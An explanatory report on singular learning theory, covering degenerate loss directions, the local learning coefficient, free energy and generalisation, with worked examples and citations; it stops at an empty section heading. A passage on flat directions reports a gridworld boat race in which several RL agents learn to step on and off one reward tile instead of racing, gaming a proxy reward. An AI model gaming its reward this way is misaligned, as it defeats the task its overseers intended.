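# Singular learning theory and local degeneracy: what the learning coefficient says about training and about interventions on it

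## What is a degenerate direction, and why do neural networks have so many?

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, trace the theory's central number, the learning coefficient, to a paper Watanabe published in 2001. The usual reference for the theory is his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*.

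For years the theory had little influence on deep learning. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) argued in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that it should have more. Some people who took up the idea work on AI safety. Jesse Hoogland co-founded Timaeus, a non-profit that applies the theory to alignment and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a network), according to *Jesse Hoogland*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Daniel Murfet left the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*.

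The theory bears on attempts to alter a network during training because the network's parameters can move in many directions without raising the training loss. Nothing in the loss would undo a change made along one of these directions.

### Loss, curvature and Fisher information

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large network has billions of them. The loss measures how badly the outputs match the training data. Plotting the loss as a height above each possible setting of the parameters gives a surface called the loss landscape. The gradient at a point gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly estimates the gradient from a random batch of data and takes a small step in the opposite direction.

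At the bottom of a valley the gradient is zero, so the cost of a small move depends on curvature. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, holds the curvature in every direction. If w\* is the bottom and δ a small displacement, then

L(w\* + δ) ≈ L(w\*) + ½ δᵀHδ.

A direction is degenerate if the loss along it stays constant or rises more slowly than a parabola, for example as the fourth power of the distance. These directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian H with eigenvalue zero. Along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue, the loss rises as a steep parabola.

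Fisher information is the corresponding quantity for the model's predictions. If a model with parameters w assigns probability p(y | x, w) to the answer y on input x, the Fisher information in a given direction is the average squared rate at which log p changes as w moves in that direction. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes the data as constraining a direction tightly where the Fisher information is large and leaving it free where the Fisher information is zero. For a network that fits the true source of the data exactly, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of the population loss, which is the loss averaged over everything the source could produce rather than over a finite training set.

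Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information is positive in every direction at every parameter setting. Linear regression normally meets both conditions. A model that fails either one is singular.

Much of classical statistics assumes regularity because a regular model's loss is bowl-shaped near the best fit, which makes it easy to analyze. The Laplace approximation, for example, replaces the spread of plausible parameters around the best fit with a Gaussian whose width comes from the Hessian. If the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, the Gaussian is infinitely wide in the corresponding direction. When Murfet and colleagues applied the approximation to the last layers of some small networks, its prediction errors were at least ten times those of the other methods they compared.

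### A model that multiplies two numbers

The smallest singular model worth working through has two parameters, a and b, and predicts a·b·x from an input x. Suppose the right answer is x itself plus some random noise. With inputs scaled so that their average square is 1, and with the constant due to noise left out, the population loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Every pair (a, b) with ab = 1 fits perfectly. The pairs (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1) all lie on the curve b = 1/a and define the same model, so the first condition for regularity fails. The second condition also fails, because the Fisher matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), and its determinant, a²b² − (ab)², is zero for every a and b.

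At (1, 1) all four entries of the Hessian equal 1. Its eigenvalues are 2, in the direction where a and b grow together, and 0, in the direction where a grows and b shrinks by the same amount. Moving a from 1 to 1.1 then has very different costs depending on b:

| New setting | Product ab | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 | 0.022 |
| (1.1, 0.9) | 0.99 | 0.00005 |
| (1.1, 1/1.1) | 1 | 0 |

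The middle row is a straight step along the zero-eigenvalue direction. A step of size t gives a product of (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t² and a loss of ½t⁴, so the loss rises only as the fourth power of t. The last row follows the curve, where the loss stays at zero.

This report uses "optimisation pressure", an informal term that is not part of the theory, for the size of the training loss gradient that pushes a displaced parameter back along a given direction. With both parameters at 1.1, the loss has a slope of 0.46 per unit of t along the line back to (1, 1). At (1.1, 0.9), the slope back is 2t³, or 0.002, which is about two hundred times weaker. Along the curve, the slope is zero, so only something other than the loss gradient can move the parameters along it, such as noise in the gradient estimates or a penalty on large weights.

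If we keep the same model but change the data so that the right answer is always 0, the loss becomes ½a²b². Levine (2026) uses nearly this function to introduce the subject in *Math for AI Safety*. The perfect fits are now the two axes, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. At (3, 0), changing a leaves the loss at 0, but changing b raises it. At the origin, changing either parameter alone leaves the loss at 0, while changing both by t raises it to ½t⁴. The origin is a singularity, a point where the set of best parameters stops being a smooth curve. It is also where there is the most room to move at low loss. The learning coefficient quantifies this room with an exponent that describes how fast it shrinks as the tolerated loss goes to zero.

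### Where the flat directions come from

A ReLU neuron, the most common simple kind, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If you double its incoming weights and bias, its output doubles, and if you then halve its outgoing weights, the rest of the network receives the same input as before. Each hidden neuron therefore has its own version of the earlier curve b = 1/a. Murfet and colleagues use this to prove that the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

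*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues symmetries of this kind for the common building blocks. Transformers, the networks behind language models, have many. An attention head, the component that carries information between positions in a text, uses its value and output matrices only through their product, so inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the function unchanged. A head of dimension 64 therefore has 64² = 4,096 free directions from these two matrices, and the query and key matrices give another 4,096. Swapping two hidden neurons also leaves the function unchanged, but it jumps to a separate copy of the solution, so it adds no free direction.

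Murfet tells Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the generic symmetries are "boring". The architecture produces them regardless of what the network has learned. The more interesting degeneracy differs from one solution to the next, as it did between (3, 0) and the origin.

Unused neurons are the simplest example. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value. If its incoming weights are also zero, the neuron is at the point where the two axes cross. Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, calls this state node-death. Increasing either set of weights alone from zero changes nothing, but increasing both in proportion to t makes the neuron's contribution grow as t² for a ReLU, and the loss as t⁴. A network that needs fewer neurons for its task can have more of them in this state.

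*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) identifies three sources of this sort of structure in networks whose neurons are all in use.

- Linearly dependent activations. Suppose some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs in a layer is zero on every training input. Adding any multiple of those weightings to the incoming weights of a neuron in the next layer then has no effect on the training data. Each dependence yields as many free directions as the next layer has neurons.
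- Linearly dependent gradients. The final output may fail to respond to some combination of the signals entering a layer. The weights that feed this combination have zero eigenvalues in the Hessian. They are not always free, because higher-order terms can still raise the loss, as in the step to (1.1, 0.9).
- ReLUs that fire on the same inputs. Two neurons that always switch on and off together act as one linear map, so some of one neuron's incoming weights can be mixed into the other's while the following layer undoes the mixing. Each such pair adds two free directions. Attention heads with identical attention patterns allow the same trick on a larger scale.

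Bushnaq and colleagues expect the coincidences in real networks to be approximate rather than exact, so moving along these directions would raise the loss slightly. They do not claim that the list is complete.

Measurements of the Hessian also show that flatness is normal. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026), the full Hessian of a small GPT-style model has a largest eigenvalue of about 217, and most of the others are near zero. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that, for a ReLU network with h hidden units, the number of eigenvalues that are exactly zero at certain symmetric points grows as h², whatever the data. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the guaranteed number is only of order h. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), Huang, Ostrow and colleagues found that the share of nearly flat directions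 in image classifiers grows with network width and shrinks as the number of image classes increases.

A near-zero eigenvalue does not by itself show that a direction is degenerate. Shirodkar distinguishes dead directions, where the Fisher information is zero, from "sloppy" ones, where it is small but positive, and a list of measured eigenvalues mixes the two. Along a sloppy direction, the loss is a very shallow parabola. It contributes as much to the theory's exponents as a steep parabola would, because those exponents describe the limit of vanishing loss.

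### Flat directions that can carry behaviour

The loss can stay constant along a direction for two quite different reasons, and a second small model shows the difference. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the right answer is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly, so the solutions form a line, as they formed a curve for a·b. But when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the model predicts w₁, which could be anything.

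Moving along the curve b = 1/a leaves the prediction unchanged for every input. This is a function-preserving direction, and Zhao and colleagues call the corresponding symmetry "functional". Moving along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 preserves the outputs on the training data but changes them elsewhere, so this direction is data-dependent. The training loss is equally flat along both directions, and so is the Fisher information if it is averaged over the training inputs. Distinguishing the two directions with either quantity therefore requires a different kind of data.

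Rescaling and the attention symmetries are function-preserving, and so is any change to the incoming weights of a neuron with no outgoing weights. The three sources in Bushnaq and colleagues' list are usually data-dependent, since each is a coincidence over the training set. For example, two neurons that fire together on every training example may not fire together on a new one. One exception is a pair of neurons with identical incoming weights. Their outputs are identical on all inputs, so shifting outgoing weight from one to the other is function-preserving. A ReLU neuron that never fires on the training data has no effect there, like a neuron with no outgoing weights, but an unfamiliar input may activate it.

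Behaviour here means the network's outputs on some input. A function-preserving move changes no output on any input, so no behaviour can be stored in it, and no test of the network's outputs could detect it. Such a move can still affect later training. The steepest curvature of the a·b loss is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so the same SGD step has different effects at the two points. Moving along a data-dependent direction, by contrast, can change behaviour on inputs absent from training, and the training loss neither favours nor penalises that change. New data can alter this. If an example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 is added to the training set, the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 is no longer flat.

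Networks with this freedom are easy to find. Huang and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 64 units to hold three one-bit memories, then moved the weights along flat directions, correcting the outputs after each step. They steered some of these walks towards unfamiliar internal workings. The resulting networks still solved the task with accuracy above 0.999. But after one steered walk, the memories drifted when the period without input was longer, and after another, the network recovered less well from a disturbance to its internal state. The walks show that such networks exist nearby, but they are little evidence of whether ordinary training would reach them, because the researchers chose where to steer. *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles* (2019) uses the same idea as a test. It perturbs a trained model along its low-curvature directions to find which predictions on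 new inputs vary, because those are the predictions that the training data did not determine.

A network's outputs on the training data can also change while the loss stays constant. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, unless a network has reached the best possible loss, two settings with equal loss may compute different functions, because improvements on some examples can offset worse results on others. They therefore replace the training loss with a "behavioural loss", which measures how far the outputs on each example have moved from the original network's. In reinforcement learning, where the score is a single reward, behaviour can vary even more without changing the score. In a gridworld boat race, Huang and colleagues started from ten agents that all followed the track, and changed their actions as much as possible while holding fixed a proxy reward for entering marked tiles. Three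 of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single tile, collecting the reward and making no progress round the track.

Most training adds weight decay, a small penalty on the size of the weights, which can push the weights along data-dependent directions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it drives the unconstrained weights to zero, so that the network ignores any variation absent from the training data. In the two-input model, among the weights that fit the training data, the penalty is smallest at w₁ = w₂ = ½. For the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the right answer is 1, but the model then predicts ½, midway between the predictions of the rule that uses only x₁ and the rule that uses only x₂.

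## What does the learning coefficient measure?

The learning coefficient is based on the volume of parameter settings that fit almost as well as a given solution.

### Volume and its exponent

Take a solution w\*, a local minimum of the population loss L, and draw a small ball around it. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w\*) by less than ε. In a regular model with d parameters, V(ε) is close to c·ε^(d/2), where the constant c depends on the curvature. Watanabe found the law that holds for singular models as well, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single solution. As ε goes to zero,

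V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of w\*, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out, and multiplying the tolerance by k multiplies the volume by k^λ. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance decreases. Watanabe's original, global coefficient uses the whole parameter space instead of a ball and equals the lowest LLC among the best solutions.

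The exponent λ is also about the number of extra bits needed to pick out the settings within ε each time an already small ε is halved. Picking out an eighth of the ball takes three yes-or-no answers, or 3 bits. Likewise, picking out the settings within ε takes −log₂ of their share of the ball, and halving ε divides that share by about 2^λ. In a regular model, each parameter accounts for half a bit per halving, so 2λ serves as an effective number of parameters.

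### Four small losses

Two parameters are enough to show the different exponents. We let both parameters run from −1 to 1, a square of area 4, to keep the integrals easy. Using a square instead of a ball changes the constants here but not λ or m.

When the loss is **w₁² + w₂²**, it is below ε inside a circle of radius √ε, whose area is πε. So λ = 1 and m = 1, as in any regular model with two parameters.

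When the loss is (u + v)², it is below ε in a diagonal strip where |u + v| < √ε. As ε shrinks, the strip narrows in proportion to √ε while its length hardly changes, so λ = ½.

For a²b², the condition is |ab| < √ε, which gives a region with four arms along the axes. In the quarter where both parameters are positive, every b qualifies when a is below √ε, which contributes an area of √ε. For larger a, b has to stay below √ε/a, and integrating that bound over a from √ε to 1 adds √ε·log(1/√ε). The four quarters have a total area of 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε). The logarithmic term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

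**w₁²w₂⁴** is below ε when |w₁|w₂² < √ε. In the positive quarter, every w₁ qualifies when w₂ is below ε^(1/4), which gives an area of ε^(1/4). For larger w₂, w₁ must be below √ε/w₂², which adds ε^(1/4) − √ε. The four quarters total 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε, so λ = ¼ and m = 1.

| Loss | λ | m | Share of the square at ε = 0.01 | Share at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% |
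| (u + v)² | ½ | 1 | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| a²b² | ½ | 2 | 33% | 5.6% |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | ¼ | 1 | 53% | 19% |

Making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the bowl's share by a factor of 100 and the strip's by a factor of about 10. The share for w₁²w₂⁴ shrinks by a factor of only 2.8. The share for a²b² shrinks by a factor of 5.9 rather than 10 because of the logarithm.

The a²b² case is the earlier two-number model with a right answer of 0. Near (3, 0), its loss is close to 4.5b², so λ = ½ and m = 1. At the origin, where the two lines of perfect fits cross, there is a larger volume of near-perfect fits, but this changes only the multiplicity: λ is still ½, while m is 2.

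### What changes λ and what does not

Rescaling from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) changed the curvature of the loss but not λ. Lau and colleagues prove that λ and m stay the same under any change of coordinates that is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Near the solution, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants. V(ε) therefore changes by at most a constant factor, which leaves its exponent the same.

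In the earlier model with ab = 1, we can use p = ab and a as coordinates instead of a and b. The loss then becomes ½(p − 1)², which doesn't depend on a, so λ = ½ and all of it comes from p. A straight step from (1, 1) along the zero-eigenvalue direction raises the loss as t⁴ only because the step leaves the curved valley ab = 1, not because the loss weakly constrains that direction.

The data distribution affects λ. In a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, if x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, the loss depends only on w₁ + w₂ and λ is ½. If the two inputs sometimes differ, the data determine both weights and λ rises to 1. In the first case, raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged only because the inputs are always equal, but λ would be the same if that change preserved the model's output on every possible input.

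Two parameter settings that compute the same function can also have different coefficients. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, study a linear network with five inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, and one output. The right answer is always zero, and the network can produce it by setting any one of its three weight matrices to zero. If the last matrix is zero, its two weights have to stay there, and λ = 1. If the middle one is zero, three combinations of weights have to stay at zero and λ = 3/2, and if the first one is zero, five do and λ = 5/2. (The paper prints the first value as ½ in its worked example, but its own formula gives 1.)

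The coefficient also depends on the architecture. Lau and colleagues show this with a one-parameter model, w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the data come from f₁, the solution is w = 1 and λ is ½. If they come from f₂, the solution is w = 0, the loss rises as w¹⁶, and λ is 1/16, so by this measure the lookup table is simpler. Using u = w⁸ as the parameter would remove the difference, but the inverse of that change is not smooth at zero, so the invariance result does not cover it. Lau and colleagues accept that λ measures how complex a solution is for a particular model, not how complex the task is. They suspect the two may be related for real neural networks, but have no proof.

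### Why counting flat directions is not enough

With a single parameter w, a loss of w² is below ε when |w| < √ε, so the exponent λ is ½. A loss of w⁴ gives λ = ¼, and a parameter that does not affect the loss gives λ = 0.

These contributions add up when the directions are separate. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026) uses a lemma by Shaowei Lin for this. If the loss is a sum of n terms with no parameters in common, λ is the sum of their coefficients, and m is the sum of their multiplicities minus (n − 1). The same holds if the loss lies between two constant multiples of such a sum. A loss of x² + y⁴ with a third, unused parameter z therefore has λ = ½ + ¼ + 0 = ¾. A sum of two copies of a²b² with no shared parameters has λ = 1 and m = 3.

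Counting ½ for each nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian gives the correct learning coefficient λ when the loss does not change at all along the flat directions. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, a²b² and w₁²w₂⁴, the Hessian is zero at the origin, so this rule gives λ = 0, but the correct values are ½, ½ and ¼.

Suzuki and colleagues work out what the rule misses in a model of test scores. The chance that a person answers a question correctly depends on a(θ − b), where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates. Suppose everyone has the same ability, and some questions have a = 0 and b equal to that ability. For these questions, changing a alone or b alone has no effect on the chance of a correct answer, as at the crossing in a²b². If r is the rank of the Fisher matrix (the number of directions with positive Fisher information)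 and S is the number of such questions, then λ = (r + S)/2, so each of them adds ½ that the rank does not include.

The Hessian does constrain λ. Muta and Imaizumi prove that λ is at least r/2, where r is now the rank of the Hessian at a local minimum. They choose coordinates in which the loss is a sum of r squares plus a remainder that depends only on the other parameters. The remainder is never negative, so dropping it can only enlarge the low-loss region, and the resulting region has an exponent of exactly r/2.

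There is also an upper limit. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, uses the bound λ ≤ (d + r)/4 for models fitted by squared error. One way to see it is that a remainder with a minimum and no quadratic part has no cubic part either. It rises no faster than a fourth power, so each of the d − r remaining directions adds at most ¼. Together the two limits are

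r/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + r)/4.

At (1, 1) in the ab = 1 model, d is 2 and r is 1, so λ lies between ½ and ¾. Graziani tightens the upper limit for networks with polynomial activations by not counting the architecture's continuous symmetries in d. The ab model has one such symmetry, and excluding it lowers the upper limit to ½, the true value of λ.

For a large network the limits are far apart. With a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 10,000, λ could be anywhere from 5,000 to 252,500. The rank is also hard to determine, because measured eigenvalues shrink gradually towards zero. The lower limit implies that the rank is at most 2λ, so Muta and Imaizumi suggest estimating λ and counting all but the largest 2λ eigenvalues as zero. This cut-off roughly matched the number of large eigenvalues in small networks with GELU activations, but their results for ReLU networks did not clearly support it. The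 theorem requires an analytic loss, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near each point, and ReLU's kink breaks that condition.

### The algebra behind the exponent

Mathematicians usually define λ through the zeta function of the loss,

ζ(z) = ∫ (L(w) − L(w\*))^z dw,

taken over the ball around w\*. The integral is finite for positive z, and it extends to negative z except at certain points, called poles, where it blows up. The largest pole is at −λ, and m is its order. An equivalent definition, which Aoyagi (2025) uses in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, takes λ as the point where integrability fails: raising the excess loss to the power −c gives a finite integral near w\* for c below λ, but not above it.

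When the loss is a product of powers, the zeta function can be computed in one line by integrating over each parameter from 0 to 1. For w², it is 1/(2z + 1), which has a pole at z = −½. For a²b², it is 1/(2z + 1)², which has a double pole at −½, so m = 2. For w₁²w₂⁴, it is 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)), whose larger pole is at −¼. These results agree with the areas worked out above.

Most losses are not products of powers, but Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolution of singularities guarantees that any analytic loss can be put in that form, up to a nonzero factor, by a change of coordinates. The change introduces a volume factor, which is also a product of powers up to a nonzero factor. If a coordinate u appears as u^(2k) in the loss and as u^h in the volume factor, it contributes the ratio (h + 1)/(2k). λ is the smallest of these ratios, so it is always rational. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the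 substitution w₁ = u, w₂ = uv gives u²(1 + v²) with volume factor |u|, so the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Exact values of λ are rare because suitable coordinates are hard to find.

### Exact values for networks

Deep linear networks, which multiply weight matrices with no activation function between them, are the main models of realistic size whose learning coefficient λ is known exactly. Aoyagi's 2024 formula needs only the layer widths and the rank of the true linear map. Lau and colleagues evaluated it for random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found that λ fell as the networks got deeper, even though they had more parameters. For a network with one hidden layer, 100 units in every layer and a true map of zero, λ is 3,750, compared with 10,000 for a regular model with the same 20,000 parameters.

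For networks with a nonlinear activation, most known results on the learning coefficient are upper bounds. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives one for networks with a single hidden layer and explains it as a shopping problem. In the simplest case, the function to be learned is zero, so every hidden neuron is redundant. The budget is then the number of input weights, and the shopper can buy at most as many items as there are output weights. The prices are the powers in the activation's Taylor series, which for tanh are 1, 3, 5 and so on. The stock at each price is the number of different terms of that power in the inputs, multiplied by the number of outputs. The shopper buys the cheapest items first, with fractions allowed, and the number of items bought is an upper bound on 2λ.

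For a tanh network with one input, one output and 100 hidden neurons, Kurumadani's bound on λ is half the number of odd numbers, starting from 1, that can be added without exceeding 100. Since 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, there are ten, so λ is at most 5. An exact formula for this case, which Watanabe (2026) quotes in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, also gives 5. The network has 200 weights, and a regular model with that many would have λ = 100. Kurumadani's bound is not always exact. For the linear network with 100 units per layer, it gives 5,000, but the true value is 3,750.

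Watanabe compares training both layers of a tanh network with training only the output layer, with the input weights left at random values. Training only the output layer gives a regular model, whose λ is half the number of output weights. With 100 inputs, 10,000 hidden neurons, 100 outputs and a target of zero, that is 500,000. Training both layers doubles the number of adjustable weights but lowers λ. Watanabe's bound gives 170,000 at these sizes, about a third of 500,000, and Kurumadani's rule gives the same value. Watanabe also gives an upper limit of about 13,737, but it relies on an approximation for extremely wide networks, and 10,000 neurons is too few for it when there are 100 inputs. A target of zero favours low values of λ because the network needs no hidden neurons to represent it.

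In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give an algorithm that always finds the exact learning coefficient λ of a two-parameter model, provided that a polynomial can replace the loss. They applied it to small networks that square their activations and reuse the same weights in every layer. With one to five layers, λ was 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. They think λ falls because reusing the weights makes the loss flatter at the origin with each extra layer. No comparable method exists for networks such as language models, so researchers estimate their λ by sampling.

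### What one number leaves out

The learning coefficient λ is a single total for each solution and contains no information about direction. The losses x² (with y free), y² (with x free) and x⁴ + y⁴ (with neither free) all have λ = ½. Knowing that λ = ½ is therefore not enough to determine which parameter of a network can be changed without raising its loss, or whether any can.

λ also does not depend on how far a free direction extends. The loss (x² + y² − R²)² is zero on a circle of radius R, and λ is ½ at every point of the circle whether R is 0.01 or 100. The parameters can move all the way around the circle without changing the loss, a distance of about 0.06 when R is 0.01 and about 628 when R is 100.

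Some singularities have no effect on the learning coefficient λ or its multiplicity m. Graziani studies networks with polynomial activations, where the set of functions a network can represent sometimes crosses itself. If the parameter settings at the crossing all have full rank apart from the architecture's symmetries, λ and m are the same there as at an ordinary point. This is because each setting lies on only one of the crossing branches, so the other branches do not affect the volume around it.

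Finally, λ describes arbitrarily small tolerances, while real training stops at some finite loss. For x² + 0.000001·y², where y is a sloppy direction, the coefficient is 1, the same as for a round bowl. But inside the square the second term never exceeds one millionth, so at tolerances well above that, such as 0.0001, y is practically unconstrained. The low-loss region is then a strip that spans the square in the y direction, and its area shrinks with an exponent of ½. The exponent rises to 1 only at much smaller tolerances.

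## Why would learning favour the more degenerate solution?

Singular learning theory has a precise answer for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings instead of settling on one. It starts from a prior distribution φ(w) and multiplies the weight of each setting w by the probability that w gave to the training data. The result is the posterior. Let L_n(w) be the average loss over n training examples, where the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The posterior weight of w is then proportional to

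e^(−n·L_n(w)) · φ(w).

A region's share of the posterior is the total weight of the settings in it. This share can be large because the region's best setting fits very well, or because a large volume of its settings fits almost as well as the best one.

### From volume to free energy

Take a region around a solution w\* with loss L. With a flat prior, a setting whose loss exceeds L by 1/n has 37% of the weight of w\*, and one whose loss exceeds L by 10/n has 0.005%. Nearly all of the region's weight comes from settings within a few multiples of 1/n of the minimum, so the total is roughly e^(−nL) times V(1/n). The volume law from the previous section gives V(1/n) ≈ c·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). The free energy F of the region is minus the logarithm of its total weight:

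F ≈ n·L + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + constant.

Lower free energy means a larger share of the posterior. The third term is small (log log n is 2.6 when n is a million), so most arguments keep just n·L + λ·log n. In a regular model with d parameters, the second term is (d/2)·log n, which is the complexity penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing statistical models.

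*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) splits the free energy differently, into n times the average training loss under the posterior plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior. The λ·log n term comes almost entirely from the divergence, which is the information needed to narrow the prior down to the parameter settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum.

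Suppose a model had two separate square regions with the same lowest loss and the same flat prior, and the loss in each was shaped like one of the small losses from the previous section: w₁² + w₂² (λ = 1) in the first and w₁²w₂⁴ (λ = ¼) in the second. The second region would have about 60 times the posterior weight of the first with 100 examples, and about 2,200 times with 10,000.

Watanabe (2024) sets out the theorem's conditions in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*. The examples must be independent draws from one fixed source, the loss must be analytic, the parameters must lie in a bounded set, and the prior must be positive at the solution. The theorem also requires relatively finite variance, which Lau and colleagues explain in two parts. All the best settings in the region must make the same predictions, and a setting's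 mean squared excess loss across examples must be at most a fixed multiple of its mean excess loss. Both parts hold automatically when the model can represent the true source exactly. Lau and colleagues consider it unclear whether the condition is reasonable for real data.

### Trading loss against λ

The same formula applies to each region of a model's parameter space, with that region's own L and λ. Watanabe shows that if there are K regions, the free energy of the whole model is within log K of the lowest regional free energy. One region therefore usually holds most of the posterior. Researchers call this internal model selection because it resembles choosing between competing models but happens inside one model.

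Suppose solution A's loss is 0.01 higher than solution B's, and its λ is 20 lower. Without the constants, their free energies differ by F(A) − F(B) = 0.01·n − 20·log n.

| Examples n | Cost of A's higher loss | Saving from A's lower λ | F(A) − F(B) | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | −128 | A |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | −84 | A |
| 19,000 | 190 | 197 | −7 | A |
| 21,000 | 210 | 199 | +11 | B |
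| 30,000 | 300 | 206 | +94 | B |

The preference flips abruptly from A to B at about n = 19,800. At 19,000 examples the odds are about 1,100 to 1 for A, and at 21,000 they are more than 50,000 to 1 for B. The constants make little difference here, since adding 10 to B's free energy would delay the flip by about 1,100 examples.

If the two losses are equal, the n·L terms cancel and learning favours the solution with the lower λ once n is large enough. The odds for that solution grow as n raised to the difference in λ. A difference of ½ gives odds of √n, or about 141 to 1 with 20,000 examples. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use this equal-loss case as the basis for a method of choosing training data.

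At equal loss, though, the constants can matter a great deal. Suppose A's λ is lower by ½ but its constant is higher by 5, perhaps because the prior gives its large weights a low probability. The lower λ gives A an advantage of ½·log n, which reaches 5 only at about 22,000 examples. If the constant is higher by 10, A needs about 485 million examples. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) calls a transition like this one "Type-B", in which the posterior moves to a solution of equal loss and lower λ as n grows.

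Chance can also outweigh λ when two solutions have the same population loss but make different predictions on the training distribution. Their total losses on a particular training set then differ by a random amount of order √n, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. If the per-example difference has a standard deviation of 0.1, the totals typically differ by about 14 at n = 20,000, while a difference of 1 in λ contributes about 10. This is why the theorem requires the best settings to make the same predictions on the training distribution. Two solutions that differ only outside that distribution avoid the problem, because they have the same loss on every training example.

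The formula compares regions, and points along a flat valley can all have the same λ even when the posterior gives them different weight. In the earlier model with ab = 1, the strip of low loss is about a seventh as wide at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), so with a flat prior the posterior has about a seventh as much weight per unit of length there. This ratio stays the same however large n becomes.

### What λ implies about errors on new data

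A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. The probability it gives to the next example equals the total weight after n + 1 examples divided by the total weight after n, so its loss on that example is F(n + 1) − F(n). In their sketch of the link to generalisation, Murfet and colleagues average this loss over possible data and subtract the unavoidable noise, which leaves λ·log(n + 1) − λ·log n, or about λ/n. The expected generalisation error, measured as the divergence of the learner's predictions from the true source, is therefore λ/n to leading order. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) already reports this as a proved result.

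For the previous section's tanh network, with 200 weights and λ = 5, the formula gives an error of 0.0005 at n = 10,000. A regular model with 200 parameters would have an error of 0.01.

The λ/n result requires the conditions of the free energy theorem and a model that can represent the source exactly. If the model cannot, the error of the best available parameter setting is added to λ/n. Predictions must also be averaged over the ordinary posterior. Watanabe gives a more general formula for posteriors in which a factor β multiplies the loss. Bayesian learning has β = 1, and larger values concentrate the posterior on the best-fitting settings. The coefficient of 1/n becomes λ/β + (1 − 1/β)·ν, where ν depends on how much the log-probabilities of the training examples vary across the posterior. At β = 10, the coefficient is 0.1λ + 0.9ν. SGD produces a single parameter setting rather than an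 average over the posterior, and Lau and colleagues write that nobody knows whether the connection between λ and generalisation holds outside Bayesian learning.

Watanabe points out that even within that setting, the region with the most posterior weight need not predict best. The free energy has a complexity term of λ·log n, but the total generalisation error over n new examples includes only λ. In the example with A and B, B predicts better once n exceeds 2,000, where 20/n falls below 0.01, but A has more posterior weight until n is almost 20,000.

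Generalisation here means performance on fresh data from the same source. In the earlier two-input model, every solution on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero excess error by this measure, whatever it predicts when the inputs differ. Levine notes more generally that the theory does not guarantee that the solution with the lowest λ implements the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut that fails on other data.

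### Pentagons and hexagons

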